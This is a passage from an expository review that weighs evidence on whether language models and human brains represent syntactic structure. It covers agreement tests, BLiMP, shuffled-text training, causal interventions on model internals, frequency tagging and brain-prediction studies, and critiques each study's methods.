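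Some of the probe scores in this experiment are less convincing, because there were only 48 sentences and the reported score is the best from all layers and five ways of combining word vectors. For Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, that means at least 80 probes. If they all guessed independently, the best would be expected to score about 67%, which is higher than the 62.5% scored by the instruction-tuned version's best probe. Luck can't explain a perfect score, but verb type might. The answer depends on whether the verb behaves like "tell" or like "promise", so a probe that recognised the type of verb could succeed even if the model had never linked "John" to "leave". Lu and colleagues also tested probes on verbs left out of training, which reduces the risk of memorisation, but verbs of the same type may have similar vectors.

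## Do language models use structure when word cues are removed?

A probe can recover a syntax tree that the model never uses, and Agarwal and colleagues found that probe scores did not predict which models were better at grammar. Researchers therefore also test what a model's predictions depend on, by removing word cues or changing the model's internal states and checking whether the predictions still follow the grammar.

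### Agreement across other nouns

An English verb agrees with its subject even when other nouns come between them. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural, although "cabinet" is closer. An intervening noun that differs in number from the subject, such as "cabinet", is called an attractor. A rule that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun before it fails when that noun is an attractor.

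In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) trained an LSTM on about 121,500 Wikipedia sentences to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. An LSTM is a neural network that reads words in order and retains information from earlier ones. For comparison, they trained networks that received only the nouns. The table shows each network's error rate.

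| Sentences | All words | Nouns only |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.8% | 4.2–4.5% |
| The last noun before the verb is an attractor | 5.4–6.5% | 40–46% |
| Four attractors | 17.6% | Up to 84% |

Overall accuracy is weak evidence of syntax because, as the first row shows, the sequence of nouns is enough for about 95% of the sentences. Sentences with attractors are a better test, and on those the network clearly used more than the nouns. It still depended on explicit markers. With one attractor inside a relative clause, its error rate was 9.9% when a word such as "that" introduced the clause and 25% when no such word did, as in "the landmarks this article lists here are".

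Unlike a language model, this network was given the right answers during training. When Linzen and colleagues trained an LSTM only to predict the next word, it did worse than chance on the harder sentences. *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) showed that this failure came from the particular network. Its better-tuned LSTM, also trained only on next-word prediction, came close to the supervised network on the same test set.

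### Sentences without a sensible meaning

Meaning can also give the answer away. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a model could choose the plural because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. To remove this cue, Gulordava and colleagues replaced each content word with a random one of the same part of speech and the same form. They left words such as "the" and "for" in place:

- **Normal:** "It presents the case for marriage equality and states …"
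- **Nonsense:** "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds …"

The model passes the second item if it gives "finds" a higher probability than "find". In every sentence, at least three words separated the two agreeing words. The table shows accuracy in percent. The last two columns show baselines, an LSTM and an N-gram model, that have access to only five words at a time.

| Language | LSTM, normal | LSTM, nonsense | Five-word LSTM, nonsense | Five-word N-gram model, nonsense |
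|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 92.1 | 85.5 | 78.0 | 52.8 |
| English | 81.0 | 74.1 | 58.2 | 43.4 |
| Hebrew | 94.7 | 80.8 | 77.5 | 61.7 |
| Russian | 96.1 | 88.8 | 85.7 | 56.8 |

The LSTM's accuracy was 7 to 14 points lower on nonsense sentences. Italian speakers' accuracy on the same test also fell, from 94.5% to 88.4%, almost the same drop as the Italian LSTM's. Much of the LSTM's accuracy on agreement therefore doesn't depend on sensible combinations of words.

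It is less clear that the LSTM's accuracy on nonsense sentences depends on phrases. The five-word LSTM, which differs from the N-gram model mainly in treating similar words alike, was 15 to 29 points more accurate on these sentences. In Russian, it came within about 3 points of the LSTM with unlimited memory. Many of the items must therefore be solvable from short sequences of word categories. Longer memory helped most in English (16 points), but the English test had only 41 original sentences of two types. On the type with an embedded clause, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 68.7% when the sentences became nonsense. The other type became easier, apparently because the replacement words were less ambiguous.

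A network can get verb agreement right over long distances without using a syntax tree. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) mentions the objection that a network could give every verb the number of the first noun in the sentence. That rule gives the correct verb in "the keys to the cabinet are", and adding more attractors would not change the result.

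Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Does BERT really agree?*, used sentence types on which two shortcuts, matching the verb to the first noun or to the nearest noun, fail on different verbs. In "the mouse that the cats chase runs", the first noun gives the wrong form for the inner verb, "chase", and the nearest noun gives the wrong form for the outer verb, "runs". On nonsense sentences, BERT did well on the inner verb but fell close to chance (50%) on the outer one. Neither shortcut explains both results, since always following the first noun would have produced errors on the inner verb, and always following the nearest noun would have put accuracy on the outer verb near 0%. A model that applied the grammar regardless of the words would have got both verbs right.

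Lasri and colleagues then replaced one word at a time in real Wikipedia sentences. Replacing words just before the verb hurt BERT's agreement performance most, even when those words belonged to a different clause and had no bearing on agreement. Replacing the subject, which determines the verb's form, had little effect as long as the new noun had the same number. This is good evidence that BERT's agreement across a clause relied partly on familiar word sequences. The evidence that BERT differs from people is weaker, because nobody tested human readers on these nonsense sentences, and the Italian speakers also made more mistakes on nonsense.

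### How far word counts get on grammar tests

Agreement is only one part of grammar. In *BLiMP*, Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) introduced the 67 sets of minimal pairs that Agarwal and colleagues later used to measure grammar. Each pair contains two slightly different sentences, only one of which is acceptable, so guessing scores 50%. The models they evaluated included a five-word N-gram model built from 3.1 billion words of news.

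| Type | Example | N-gram | LSTM | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular verb forms | Aaron broke/broken the unicycle | 79.5 | 89.1 | 84.1 | 97.0 |
| Verbs and their objects | Rose wasn't disturbing/boasting Mark | 71.9 | 73.2 | 78.3 | 90.0 |
| Subject–verb agreement | These casseroles disgust/disgusts Kayla | 60.3 | 80.1 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Limits on questions | Which bikes is John fixing?/Which is John fixing bikes? | 57.2 | 46.6 | 70.6 | 84.9 |
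| Reflexive pronouns | Many girls insulted themselves/herself | 47.9 | 91.7 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| All 12 types | | 61.2 | 69.8 | 81.5 | 88.6 |

If a model can solve a share *s* of the items and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is

s + (1 − s)/2

An accuracy of 61.2% then means that local word counts can solve 22% of items, and 79.5% means they can solve 59%. These shares are rough because word counts can also mislead, and the N-gram model scored only 36.9% on one type of item. But they show that a high score on irregular verb forms is poor evidence of syntax. The LSTM's 73.2% on verbs and their objects is barely higher than what word counts achieve.

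Warstadt and colleagues conclude from the N-gram model's low overall score that local co-occurrence is probably not enough to solve BLiMP. This holds for counts of specific words. When they put an adjective between a determiner and its noun, as in "that nice man/men", the N-gram model lost 35 points on average and the neural models only 3 to 5. But a short rule about word categories would also handle the adjective, and the five-word LSTM showed how much such rules can add. GPT-2 could have earned its near-perfect score on reflexives, as in "many girls insulted themselves", just by matching a plural pronoun to a plural noun two words earlier.

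BLiMP's templates also often produce sentences with little structural variety, as *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) notes. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review that includes BLiMP scores from 25 papers, reports that newer models do very well on the benchmark, but advises keeping the benchmark's limitations in mind when reading the scores. N-gram models remain a useful check on new tests. They averaged 63.2% on *BLiMPPI* (2026), a multilingual test of words such as "any" and "ever", which need a context such as a negation or a question.

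### Training on shuffled text

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, removed word order from the training text instead of the test. They trained RoBERTa on books and Wikipedia after shuffling the words of each sentence so that none stayed in its original place. They trained another version on words drawn at random according to their frequency, which also removed information about which words occur together. They then fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on each benchmark task with words in the normal order. The probe and the agreement tests used the models without fine-tuning.

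| Test (accuracy in percent) | Normal text | Shuffled sentences | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 86.1 | 82.6 | 71.9 |
| Do two sentences with similar words mean the same? | 94.5 | 89.7 | 58.6 |
| Probe for dependency links | 87.0 | 79.4 | 80.1 |
| Agreement, Wikipedia sentences | 91.2 | 59.0 | 65.4 |
| Agreement, constructed sentences | 88.1 | 70.7 | 50.1 |
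| Agreement, nonsense sentences | 68.7 | 68.1 | 60.9 |

Shuffling lowered scores by only 3.3 points on average across the benchmark tasks measured by accuracy. Sinha and colleagues conclude that knowledge of which words occur together largely explains the success of such training. A probe still found 80% of the links in a model that had never seen a real sentence in training. That probe was a neural network, and Hewitt and Liang had already shown with control tasks how much such probes can learn by themselves.

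The agreement tests separated the models much better. Shuffling lowered scores by 32 points on Wikipedia sentences and 17 on constructed ones, so normal training must teach something about order that these tests require. The normal model had almost no advantage in the nonsense row, but this is only weak evidence that the knowledge depends on familiar words, because the scores varied a great deal (standard deviations of 11.6 and 14.4 points).

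In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) argue that Sinha and colleagues' shuffling left some order behind. RoBERTa splits rarer words into pieces, and Sinha and colleagues shuffled the words before splitting them. The pieces of a word therefore stayed together in the right order, and the model could learn from them that neighbouring positions matter. Short sentences also keep some of their original word pairs by chance. Ravishankar and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 10,000 word pairs to tell which word came first in a normal sentence. It was right 80% of the time with the normal model, 72% with the one trained on shuffled text, and 50% with a model that received no information about position.

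Another reply is that the tasks were too easy. In "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", a reader has to work out who explained what to whom before deciding who "he" is. On a group of tasks that included such sentences, shuffling lowered scores by an average of 8.1 points, compared with 1.75 on two other tasks. Sinha and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. When they also shuffled the words during fine-tuning, accuracy on some tasks still fell only slightly, so those tasks can hardly require much syntax.

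The benchmark results are therefore stronger evidence about the tests than about the models. They show that a system can score well without learning normal word order beforehand, but they don't establish that the normally trained model gets its scores that way. Frank and Yang's simulation has the same limit, because it showed only that word properties could produce the brain responses.

### Changing a feature inside the model

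An intervention addresses this gap by changing the information in question and observing the effect. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, did this with BERT and sentences such as "the skater the officers love ___ happy". The missing verb lies outside the relative clause "the officers love", so it should be "is". If BERT treated it as part of the clause, it should agree with "officers" instead and become "are". They proceeded as follows:

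1. They collected BERT's vectors for words inside and outside relative clauses. The same words appeared in both groups. For example, "book" is inside one in "my cousin that liked the book hated movies" but not in "my cousin liked the book and hated movies".
2. They trained simple classifiers to separate the two groups. Each classifier gave a direction in the vector space, and they used eight. All the verbs were in the past tense, which hides number, so the directions should not contain it.
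3. They moved the missing verb's vector along these directions, towards "inside" or "outside", and left the rest of the vector alone.
4. They ran the remaining layers and compared the probabilities of "is" and "are".

Suppose a vector has two numbers and only the second encodes the clause, with positive values meaning "inside" and negative values meaning "outside". At the intervention strength Ravfogel and colleagues used, (3, −1) becomes (3, 4) for "inside" and (3, −4) for "outside".

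The average probability of the wrong verb was 8% before the change. Moving the vector towards "inside" raised this probability by up to 14 points. Moving the vector towards "outside" lowered it by at most 2 points, which was within the margin of error, but there was little room for improvement. In sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, the probability fell by up to 16 points. It did not change significantly in sentences without an attractor, as expected from the grammar, and moving the vector in random directions had no systematic effect.

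The classifiers found the clause information in every layer, but changing it had the predicted effect only in the middle layers. This is direct evidence that a probe can detect information that lacks the predicted effect on the output. Directions from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly, so BERT's information about clause boundaries is at least partly general. The experiment did not test deeper hierarchy, because it left out relative clauses inside other relative clauses.

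### Do the effects carry over to new words?

Changing a direction can alter a model's predictions without involving structure, because the direction may encode only that "who" occurred earlier or that certain nouns usually go with certain verbs. The lexical account predicts that intervention effects will weaken or disappear when the words change, whereas the structural account predicts that they will survive.

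Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, looked for effects that carry over between sentence types. In "I know who the man liked", the filler "who" is the object of "liked", so there is a gap where the object would normally be and the sentence can end there. "I know that the man liked" needs another word, such as "him". The team trained a direction *a* to carry this difference between sentences. If *s* is a vector from the "who" sentence and *b* the matching vector from the "that" sentence, the intervention replaces *b* with

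b + (s·a − b·a)a

This copies the value along *a* from one sentence to the other and changes nothing else. If it works, a full stop becomes more likely after "I know that the man liked".

One study used seven constructions, including questions, relative clauses and sentences like "it was the boy that the man liked", where "the boy" is a filler, a phrase understood as the object of the later verb "liked". In three sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, a direction in the model's activations trained on some constructions also worked on a construction left out of training. The effect was significantly larger than in two controls, one using subject–verb agreement and the other using sentences with the same possible next words but no filler.

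Transfer still depended partly on the words. Even within a single construction, it was weaker when one sentence was about a person and the other about a thing, which changes "who" to "what" but not the structure. Sentences such as "actually, the boy, the man liked", which have a noun phrase where the others often have "who" or "what", also gained relatively little from the other constructions. Boguraev and colleagues attribute this to linguistic differences between these sentences and the more common types, but a direction that partly encoded question words would give the same result.

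Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, switched off parts of seven other language models. For each set of sentence pairs in BLiMP, they used half the pairs to find the 1% of units that best distinguished acceptable from unacceptable sentences. Setting these units to zero lowered accuracy on the other half by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for randomly chosen units. The drop ranged from 0.8 to 20.9 points across models. Different kinds of agreement also shared more units with one another (15–23%) than with other parts of grammar (6–8%). But both halves of each set came from the same templates and vocabulary, so the drop in accuracy is weak evidence that these units also matter for sentences with new words.

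The strictest test with new words is in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026). They generated a second set of sentences from a vocabulary that shared no words with the first. Their method, which needs no training, copies the whole output of one component from one sentence to its counterpart and measures the change in the next word's probability. In the 1-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a few attention heads (components that move information between words) mattered in all the filler-gap constructions, and the results were consistent across both vocabularies. Strengthening the components they identified also improved the models' accuracy on acceptability tests.

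The trained-direction method that Boguraev and colleagues used gave much less stable results on the new vocabulary, so part of the transfer they found may depend on the training vocabulary. For "any" and "ever", Kumon and Yanaka found no mechanism common to all the constructions, and they suggest that these words depend on meaning as well as syntax.

The filler-gap result is good evidence against an explanation based on particular words, but it does not rule out one based on sequences of word categories, because the sentences follow fixed patterns. A model that had learned to predict no object after a filler, an article, a noun and a verb would pass the test with any vocabulary.

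Boguraev and colleagues came closer to testing this by taking directions trained on one-clause sentences and applying them to two-clause sentences, such as "I know who the boy said that the man liked". The effect dropped at "said", stayed weak for the next few words, and recovered at "liked", where the gap is. A fixed sequence of categories does not easily explain the recovery. The drop is harder to interpret because the one-clause sentences did not contain verbs such as "said", and the direction may have failed on them only for that reason.

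## Can one test for syntax be applied to both models and brains?

Most of the brain studies looked for rhythms, while most of the model studies used probes or pairs of sentences, so their results are hard to compare. An, Song and colleagues (2025) applied frequency tagging to both models and brains in *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)*. Their team included Nai Ding, who led the 2016 experiments.

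### Frequency tagging inside a language model

An and colleagues joined four-word English sentences and four-syllable Chinese ones into continuous text and fed it to six models: GPT-2 (a version trained on Chinese), Gemma, Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and GLM-4. They recorded single units in the part of each layer that processes each word's vector separately. Each unit gives one number per English word or Chinese syllable. These numbers have no timing of their own, so they treated them as a signal with four values per second, which makes sentences recur at 1 Hz and phrases at 2 Hz.

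They selected units in three steps:

1. They took the Fourier transform of a unit's signal and compared it with 1,000 random reorderings of the same values. The unit passed if the real part of its 1 Hz or 2 Hz component fell outside the middle 95% of the reordered results.
2. They ran a control text in which the words of each sentence were in random order, and calculated how much stronger the unit's component was for the intact text, in standardised units.
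3. They called it a sentence unit (1 Hz) or a phrase unit (2 Hz) if this difference was at least two standard deviations above the mean difference.

Because the third step uses a relative threshold, about 2.3% of units would exceed it even if every difference were noise, assuming the differences were normally distributed. Finding sentence and phrase units in all six models is therefore weak evidence of syntax. Their location is more informative. They were most common in the early layers of Gemma, the middle layers of GPT-2, and the later layers of GLM-4 and the Llama models.

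The first step may also miss relevant units. In the position formula, the real part at 1 Hz is p₀ − p₂. A unit that responds only to the last word of each sentence has the averages 0, 0, 0, 1, so its real part is zero, even though it has the same power at 1 Hz as a unit that responds only to the first word. If the signal starts at the beginning of a sentence, the rule as written would reject a unit that marks completed sentences.

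In the brain experiment, 26 Mandarin speakers with depth electrodes heard 40 trials of four-syllable sentences and 40 of two-syllable phrases. The share of recording channels that followed phrases fell from the primary auditory cortex towards the inferior frontal gyrus, while the share that followed sentences rose. Across regions, the two shares were not significantly correlated. In the models, layers with many sentence units also had many phrase units (correlations of 0.75 to 0.99). An and colleagues conclude that the brain handles phrases and sentences in different regions, whereas models handle them in the same layers.

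The brain result comes from only 12 regions per hemisphere, too few to establish independence. The right hemisphere's correlation of −0.20 is compatible with true values from about −0.7 to 0.4. That range excludes correlations as high as those in the models, but those have a simple lexical explanation. A unit that responds to verbs has power at both 1 and 2 Hz in the English sentences, so a layer with many such units would score highly at both frequencies.

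### What the shuffled control removes

An and colleagues added the shuffled control because of Frank and Yang's simulation. Shuffling stops parts of speech from recurring at fixed positions, but it also destroys the phrases. The table compares two invented units, one that responds to every verb and one that responds whenever a grammatical sentence is complete. Each cell gives the power at 1 Hz and 2 Hz, calculated from the position formulas.

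| Text | Verb unit | Sentence-completion unit |
|---|---|---|
| Intact ("dry fur rubs skin") | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Each pair reversed ("fur dry skin rubs") | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

After shuffling, a verb is equally likely at each position, so the verb unit's averages are all ¼ and its power is zero. The completion unit also stops responding, because shuffled words rarely form a sentence. Both units therefore differ from the control by the same amount, so the difference cannot show whether a unit responds to words or to structure.

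The paper describes the control in two incompatible ways. It accurately says that the control isolates "the syntactic and lexical contribution", but it also says that the method separates structure from lexical regularities. The control does rule out some other explanations, such as a response to changes of topic alone. Each group of four shuffled words still comes from one sentence, so the topic still changes every four words, and a unit that responded only to those changes should respond to both texts.

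The selection rule for the brain recordings was even looser. A channel only had to pass the reordering test on its phase coherence, and the rule did not use the shuffled speech. About 5% of channels would pass such a test by chance.

Reversed pairs would separate the two invented units, as the last row shows. Phrases of mixed types, or the same words in two contexts, would also help. Testing a model on these conditions would require only new text, but none of the paper's nine appendices includes any of them.

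The appendices add longer, more natural sentences. Eight-word sentences produced peaks at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 Hz, and nine-word sentences at about 0.44, 0.89, 1.33 and 1.78 Hz. An and colleagues attribute the higher peaks to phrases of two or three words and to a break in the middle of the sentence. But the lowest frequency in each set is the sentence rate, and the others are exact multiples of it. A unit that responded only to the first word of every nine-word sentence would produce all four peaks with equal power. The peaks therefore show that something in the response repeats once per sentence, but they are weak evidence that the response tracks phrases within the sentence.

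In another appendix, one Mandarin speaker heard English translations of the Chinese sentences and again showed peaks at 1 and 2 Hz. An and colleagues take this as a sign of general grouping mechanisms rather than the word statistics of one language. But the translations also have a regular order of word types, so the lexical account predicts the same peaks.

### How similar are the units and the electrodes?

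An and colleagues also scored how closely each model resembled the brain. They divided the material into six sets of trials and, for each model unit and brain channel, measured how similar the spectra were between each pair of sets. They then correlated the pattern of similarities in each model layer with the pattern in each brain channel and averaged the 100 highest correlations.

GPT-2 scored highest, with 0.65 for the left hemisphere and 0.44 for the right. Llama 3.1 scored 0.51 for the left, lower than the older Llama 2, which scored 0.65. An and colleagues interpret the higher left-hemisphere scores as a sign that the models resemble the brain's language areas.

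Averaging only the best channels inflates these scores. Six sets give just 15 pairs, and random correlations over 15 values have a standard deviation of about 0.27. To use invented channel counts, if no channel were related to the model, the best 100 out of 1,000 would still average about 0.47, and the best 100 out of 2,000 about 0.55. If the team selected channels separately in each hemisphere, the hemisphere with more electrodes would tend to score higher for this reason alone.

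This problem is less likely to affect comparisons between models, because they use the same electrodes. But the gap between the two Llama versions nearly disappeared with a second method, which predicted the brain's spectrum from the model's (0.463 for Llama 3.1 and 0.472 for Llama 2). Llama 3.1 scored slightly higher for the two-syllable phrases. The evidence that newer models are less brain-like is therefore weak.

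### Predicting brain activity from a model's states

A more common way to compare models and brains is to predict brain recordings from a model's vectors. Researchers give the model the same text that people read or heard, fit a regression from its vectors to the recordings, and test the regression on new sentences. To find out what the prediction depends on, they can remove information from the text or the vectors and measure how much accuracy falls.

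Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, did this with GPT2-xl and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recordings from 10 people who had read 627 English sentences. fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen in small volumes of the brain called voxels. Kauf and colleagues trained the regression on intact sentences, then gave GPT2-xl altered versions and tried to predict the brain's response to the originals.

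| What the model received | Correlation with the brain response | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 0.35 | |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | 0.32 | 8% |
| All words in reverse order | 0.27 | 24% |
| Content words only | 0.28 | 20% |
| Nouns only | 0.21 | 42% |
| Function words only | 0.06 | 83% |
| A paraphrase | 0.31 | 11% |
| A different sentence from the same passage | 0.31 | 13% |
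| A different sentence on the same topic | 0.11 | 68% |

Kauf and colleagues conclude that word meaning contributes much more than syntactic form. The pattern was similar when they also trained the regression on altered sentences, so the unfamiliarity of the altered text does not explain it.

Their conclusion is about the match between the model and these recordings, and is weaker evidence about how the brain processes syntax. The analysis used one response per sentence in each voxel, so it cannot show how phrases build up from word to word. The altered texts also retain some structure. From "beekeeper's interest conserve local plants produce pollen", a reader can still guess that the plants produce the pollen. Reversing the word order, which keeps every word, reduced accuracy slightly more than deleting all the function words.

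### When neighbouring recordings give the answer away

A further problem is that Kauf and colleagues assigned sentences to training and test sets at random, so sentences from the same passage could end up in both. Brain recordings made close together in time tend to resemble each other whatever the text, and this resemblance can improve a regression's predictions on the test set.

*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on the same recordings and two other datasets. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues had used all three in a 2021 study that linked a model's skill at predicting words to its skill at predicting brain activity. Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline with no information about language. It assigned similar numbers to neighbouring recordings in the same passage and unrelated numbers to recordings from different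 passages. With random splits, it predicted brain activity at least as well as GPT2-xl on all three datasets.

With each passage kept entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, this baseline necessarily dropped to zero. GPT2-xl still predicted brain activity, but less well. Among models that use context, the link between how well a model predicted words and how well it predicted brain activity was no longer significant.

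This especially weakens Kauf's comparison. With random splits, a regression can score well by identifying which passage a sentence comes from. Content words such as "beekeeper" and "pollen" identify the passage, while function words and word order reveal little about it, so content words would have an advantage even if the brain's response to a sentence had nothing to do with the meaning of its words. The high score for a different sentence from the same passage fits this explanation, but it is partly an artefact because about 54% of the sentences in that condition had kept their original place. Kauf and colleagues report the same main pattern after reducing that share to 17%.

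Keeping passages together does not remove every confound, because a sentence's length and its position in the passage also predict brain activity. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) added features in order of complexity and calculated how much of GPT2-xl's success these features could account for in each of the two experiments in Kauf's dataset.

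| Features | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Plus word vectors | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Plus word senses | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Plus syntactic vectors | 89.9% | 97.8% |

Syntax added only about 4 to 5 percentage points, but it was entered last, so this gain includes only what the simpler features had not already explained. For example, longer sentences tend to have deeper trees, and this order attributes the effect shared by length and depth to length.

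The later paper by Hadidi and colleagues tested word vectors and syntactic vectors separately against position and word count. These two simple measures accounted for about 55% of what the word vectors predicted and over 80% of what the syntactic vectors predicted. They conclude that the dataset is poorly suited to finding out which linguistic features matter. This undermines Kauf's ranking of meaning above syntax, but it does not support the opposite ranking.

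These criticisms apply to three small datasets of five to ten people each. *Open reviews* (2025), a set of comments on the preprint, agrees about the errors but warns against dismissing the whole field. It notes that most studies already keep neighbouring recordings together, and that others have found the link with word prediction in much larger samples. Hadidi and colleagues limit their published conclusions in the same way.

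### Attempts to isolate syntax in the model's vectors

These studies compute syntactic vectors with a method close to one in *Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in the Brain with Deep Networks* (Caucheteux, Gramfort and King, 2021). To get a syntactic vector for "dry fur rubs skin", a researcher generates many sentences with the same structure but different content words, such as "fat rat sensed fear", and averages the model's vectors for them. Averaging largely cancels out the individual meanings and leaves the properties the sentences share.

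The survey *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (2023) reports that Caucheteux and colleagues found that syntax and meaning draw on a common, widely distributed network instead of separate modules. Their data splits kept neighbouring recordings together, so the problem with random splits does not affect this result. But the sentences they averaged over also share the order of their parts of speech. The response of a model unit that detected only verbs would therefore remain after averaging and count as syntactic, and the same unit would pass An's test.

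*Information-Restricted Neural Language Models Reveal Different Brain Regions' Sensitivity to Semantics* (2023) found a somewhat different result by comparing vectors limited to syntactic information with vectors limited to semantic information. Each kind improved predictions by about 5% beyond the other, but syntax did so mainly in a few areas, including the superior temporal and inferior frontal gyri, while meaning did so across a wide network. The two findings are compatible if the areas that respond to syntax also respond to meaning.

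In *Joint processing of linguistic properties in brains and language models*, Oota, Gupta and Toneva (2022) left the text unchanged and removed information about one linguistic property at a time from the model's vectors. They then used the altered vectors to predict fMRI recordings of people listening to a story. Every removal made the predictions significantly worse. Two syntactic properties, the depth of the syntax tree and the largest phrases in the sentence, had the greatest effect on how prediction accuracy changed from layer to layer.

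This is better evidence for syntax than a comparison of total scores, because it shows that the model's predictions depend on information related to tree structure. But removing one property also removes part of any property correlated with it. Removing tree depth probably removes some information about sentence length, which can predict brain activity by itself. A stricter test would remove length first and check whether removing depth still makes a difference.

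Other studies also find a contribution from syntax. According to the survey *Mapping Brains with Language Models* (2023), Reddy and Wehbe found in 2021 that syntactic features improved predictions even after correcting for how hard the text was to process. *From Language to Cognition* (2025) concludes that formal linguistic structure describes the brain's language network better than broader abilities such as reasoning do. This only partly agrees with the structural account, because formal knowledge of a language includes word-level patterns as well as phrases.

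### A stricter standard that no model met

In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia (2026) required a model to predict brain recordings more accurately than controls such as random features and the model's own features shifted in time. The model also had to reproduce patterns shared between recordings, lose accuracy selectively when Jia removed a particular mechanism, and match the recordings almost as closely as they matched one another. None of the 146 final comparisons, drawn from three main datasets, met all these requirements.

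Jia checked that the method could detect real patterns. In one dataset, recordings from one run matched those from another, and a simulated signal passed every test. Even so, the failure is only weak evidence that models and brains have nothing in common. In the prediction test, only 35 of 414 comparisons had a positive correlation with brain activity even before the controls. Many other studies find positive correlations, so this analysis may have missed activity that the models could predict. Jia also limits the conclusion to the processed data used in the study.

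*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* gives a more favourable result. It reports that correlations between models and brains survive when the vectors have fewer dimensions, and that they are specific to models trained on human language. The number of dimensions is therefore unlikely to explain the correlations. The result does not favour syntax over word statistics, because a model learns both from human language.

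### Where brains and models differ as test cases

In both brains and models, it is hard to test for phrases separately from word patterns. Most brain-prediction studies use news or stories. The dataset paper *SIGNAL* argues for using sentences with controlled linguistic properties instead. The brain and model results also partly agree, since grammatical nonsense weakened both the probes' performance and some brain responses without eliminating either.

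The two cases differ in what an experimenter can do:

| | Brain recordings | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | High, so results depend on averaging | Almost none for a fixed model and text |
| Amount of material | Limited by the listener's time | Practically unlimited |
| Past learning | Mostly unknown and unchangeable | Open to retraining on chosen text |
| Interventions | Few and imprecise | Possible on any unit or direction |
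| Other influences | Attention, task and imagined prosody | Text format and repetition in the input |

Researchers can retrain models, as Sinha and colleagues did with shuffled text, to run experiments that nobody could run on people. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes models trained to predict brain activity poorly while still predicting words well. Across more than 200 tasks, their performance dropped most on those involving meaning and syntax. The paper concludes that a match with the brain is necessary for linguistic competence.

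A simpler explanation is that the training removed information needed both to predict brain activity and to perform the language tasks. If much of that information is about word meaning, a model trained to hide it from the regression could also do worse on the tasks, even if similarity to the brain does not itself improve performance. Comparing these models with others that had lost the same amount of word information would test this.

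The precision of model experiments can also make their samples seem larger than they are. An and colleagues examined thousands of units, but these came from only six models, some of which were successive versions of the same model. Units in one model are no more independent than electrodes in one person. The study's 26 patients are more independent cases, although each recording is much noisier and the electrodes covered only the places that treatment required.

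Switching off An's sentence and phrase units could show whether they matter for grammar. Kryvosheieva and colleagues did this with their own units, but An and colleagues did not. If silencing An's units damaged agreement across clauses more than silencing other units that respond equally strongly to verbs or nouns, that would be evidence that the model uses them for structure. Even then, an electrode with the same peaks might record a different process, because a verb detector and a sentence-completion detector can have identical spectra.
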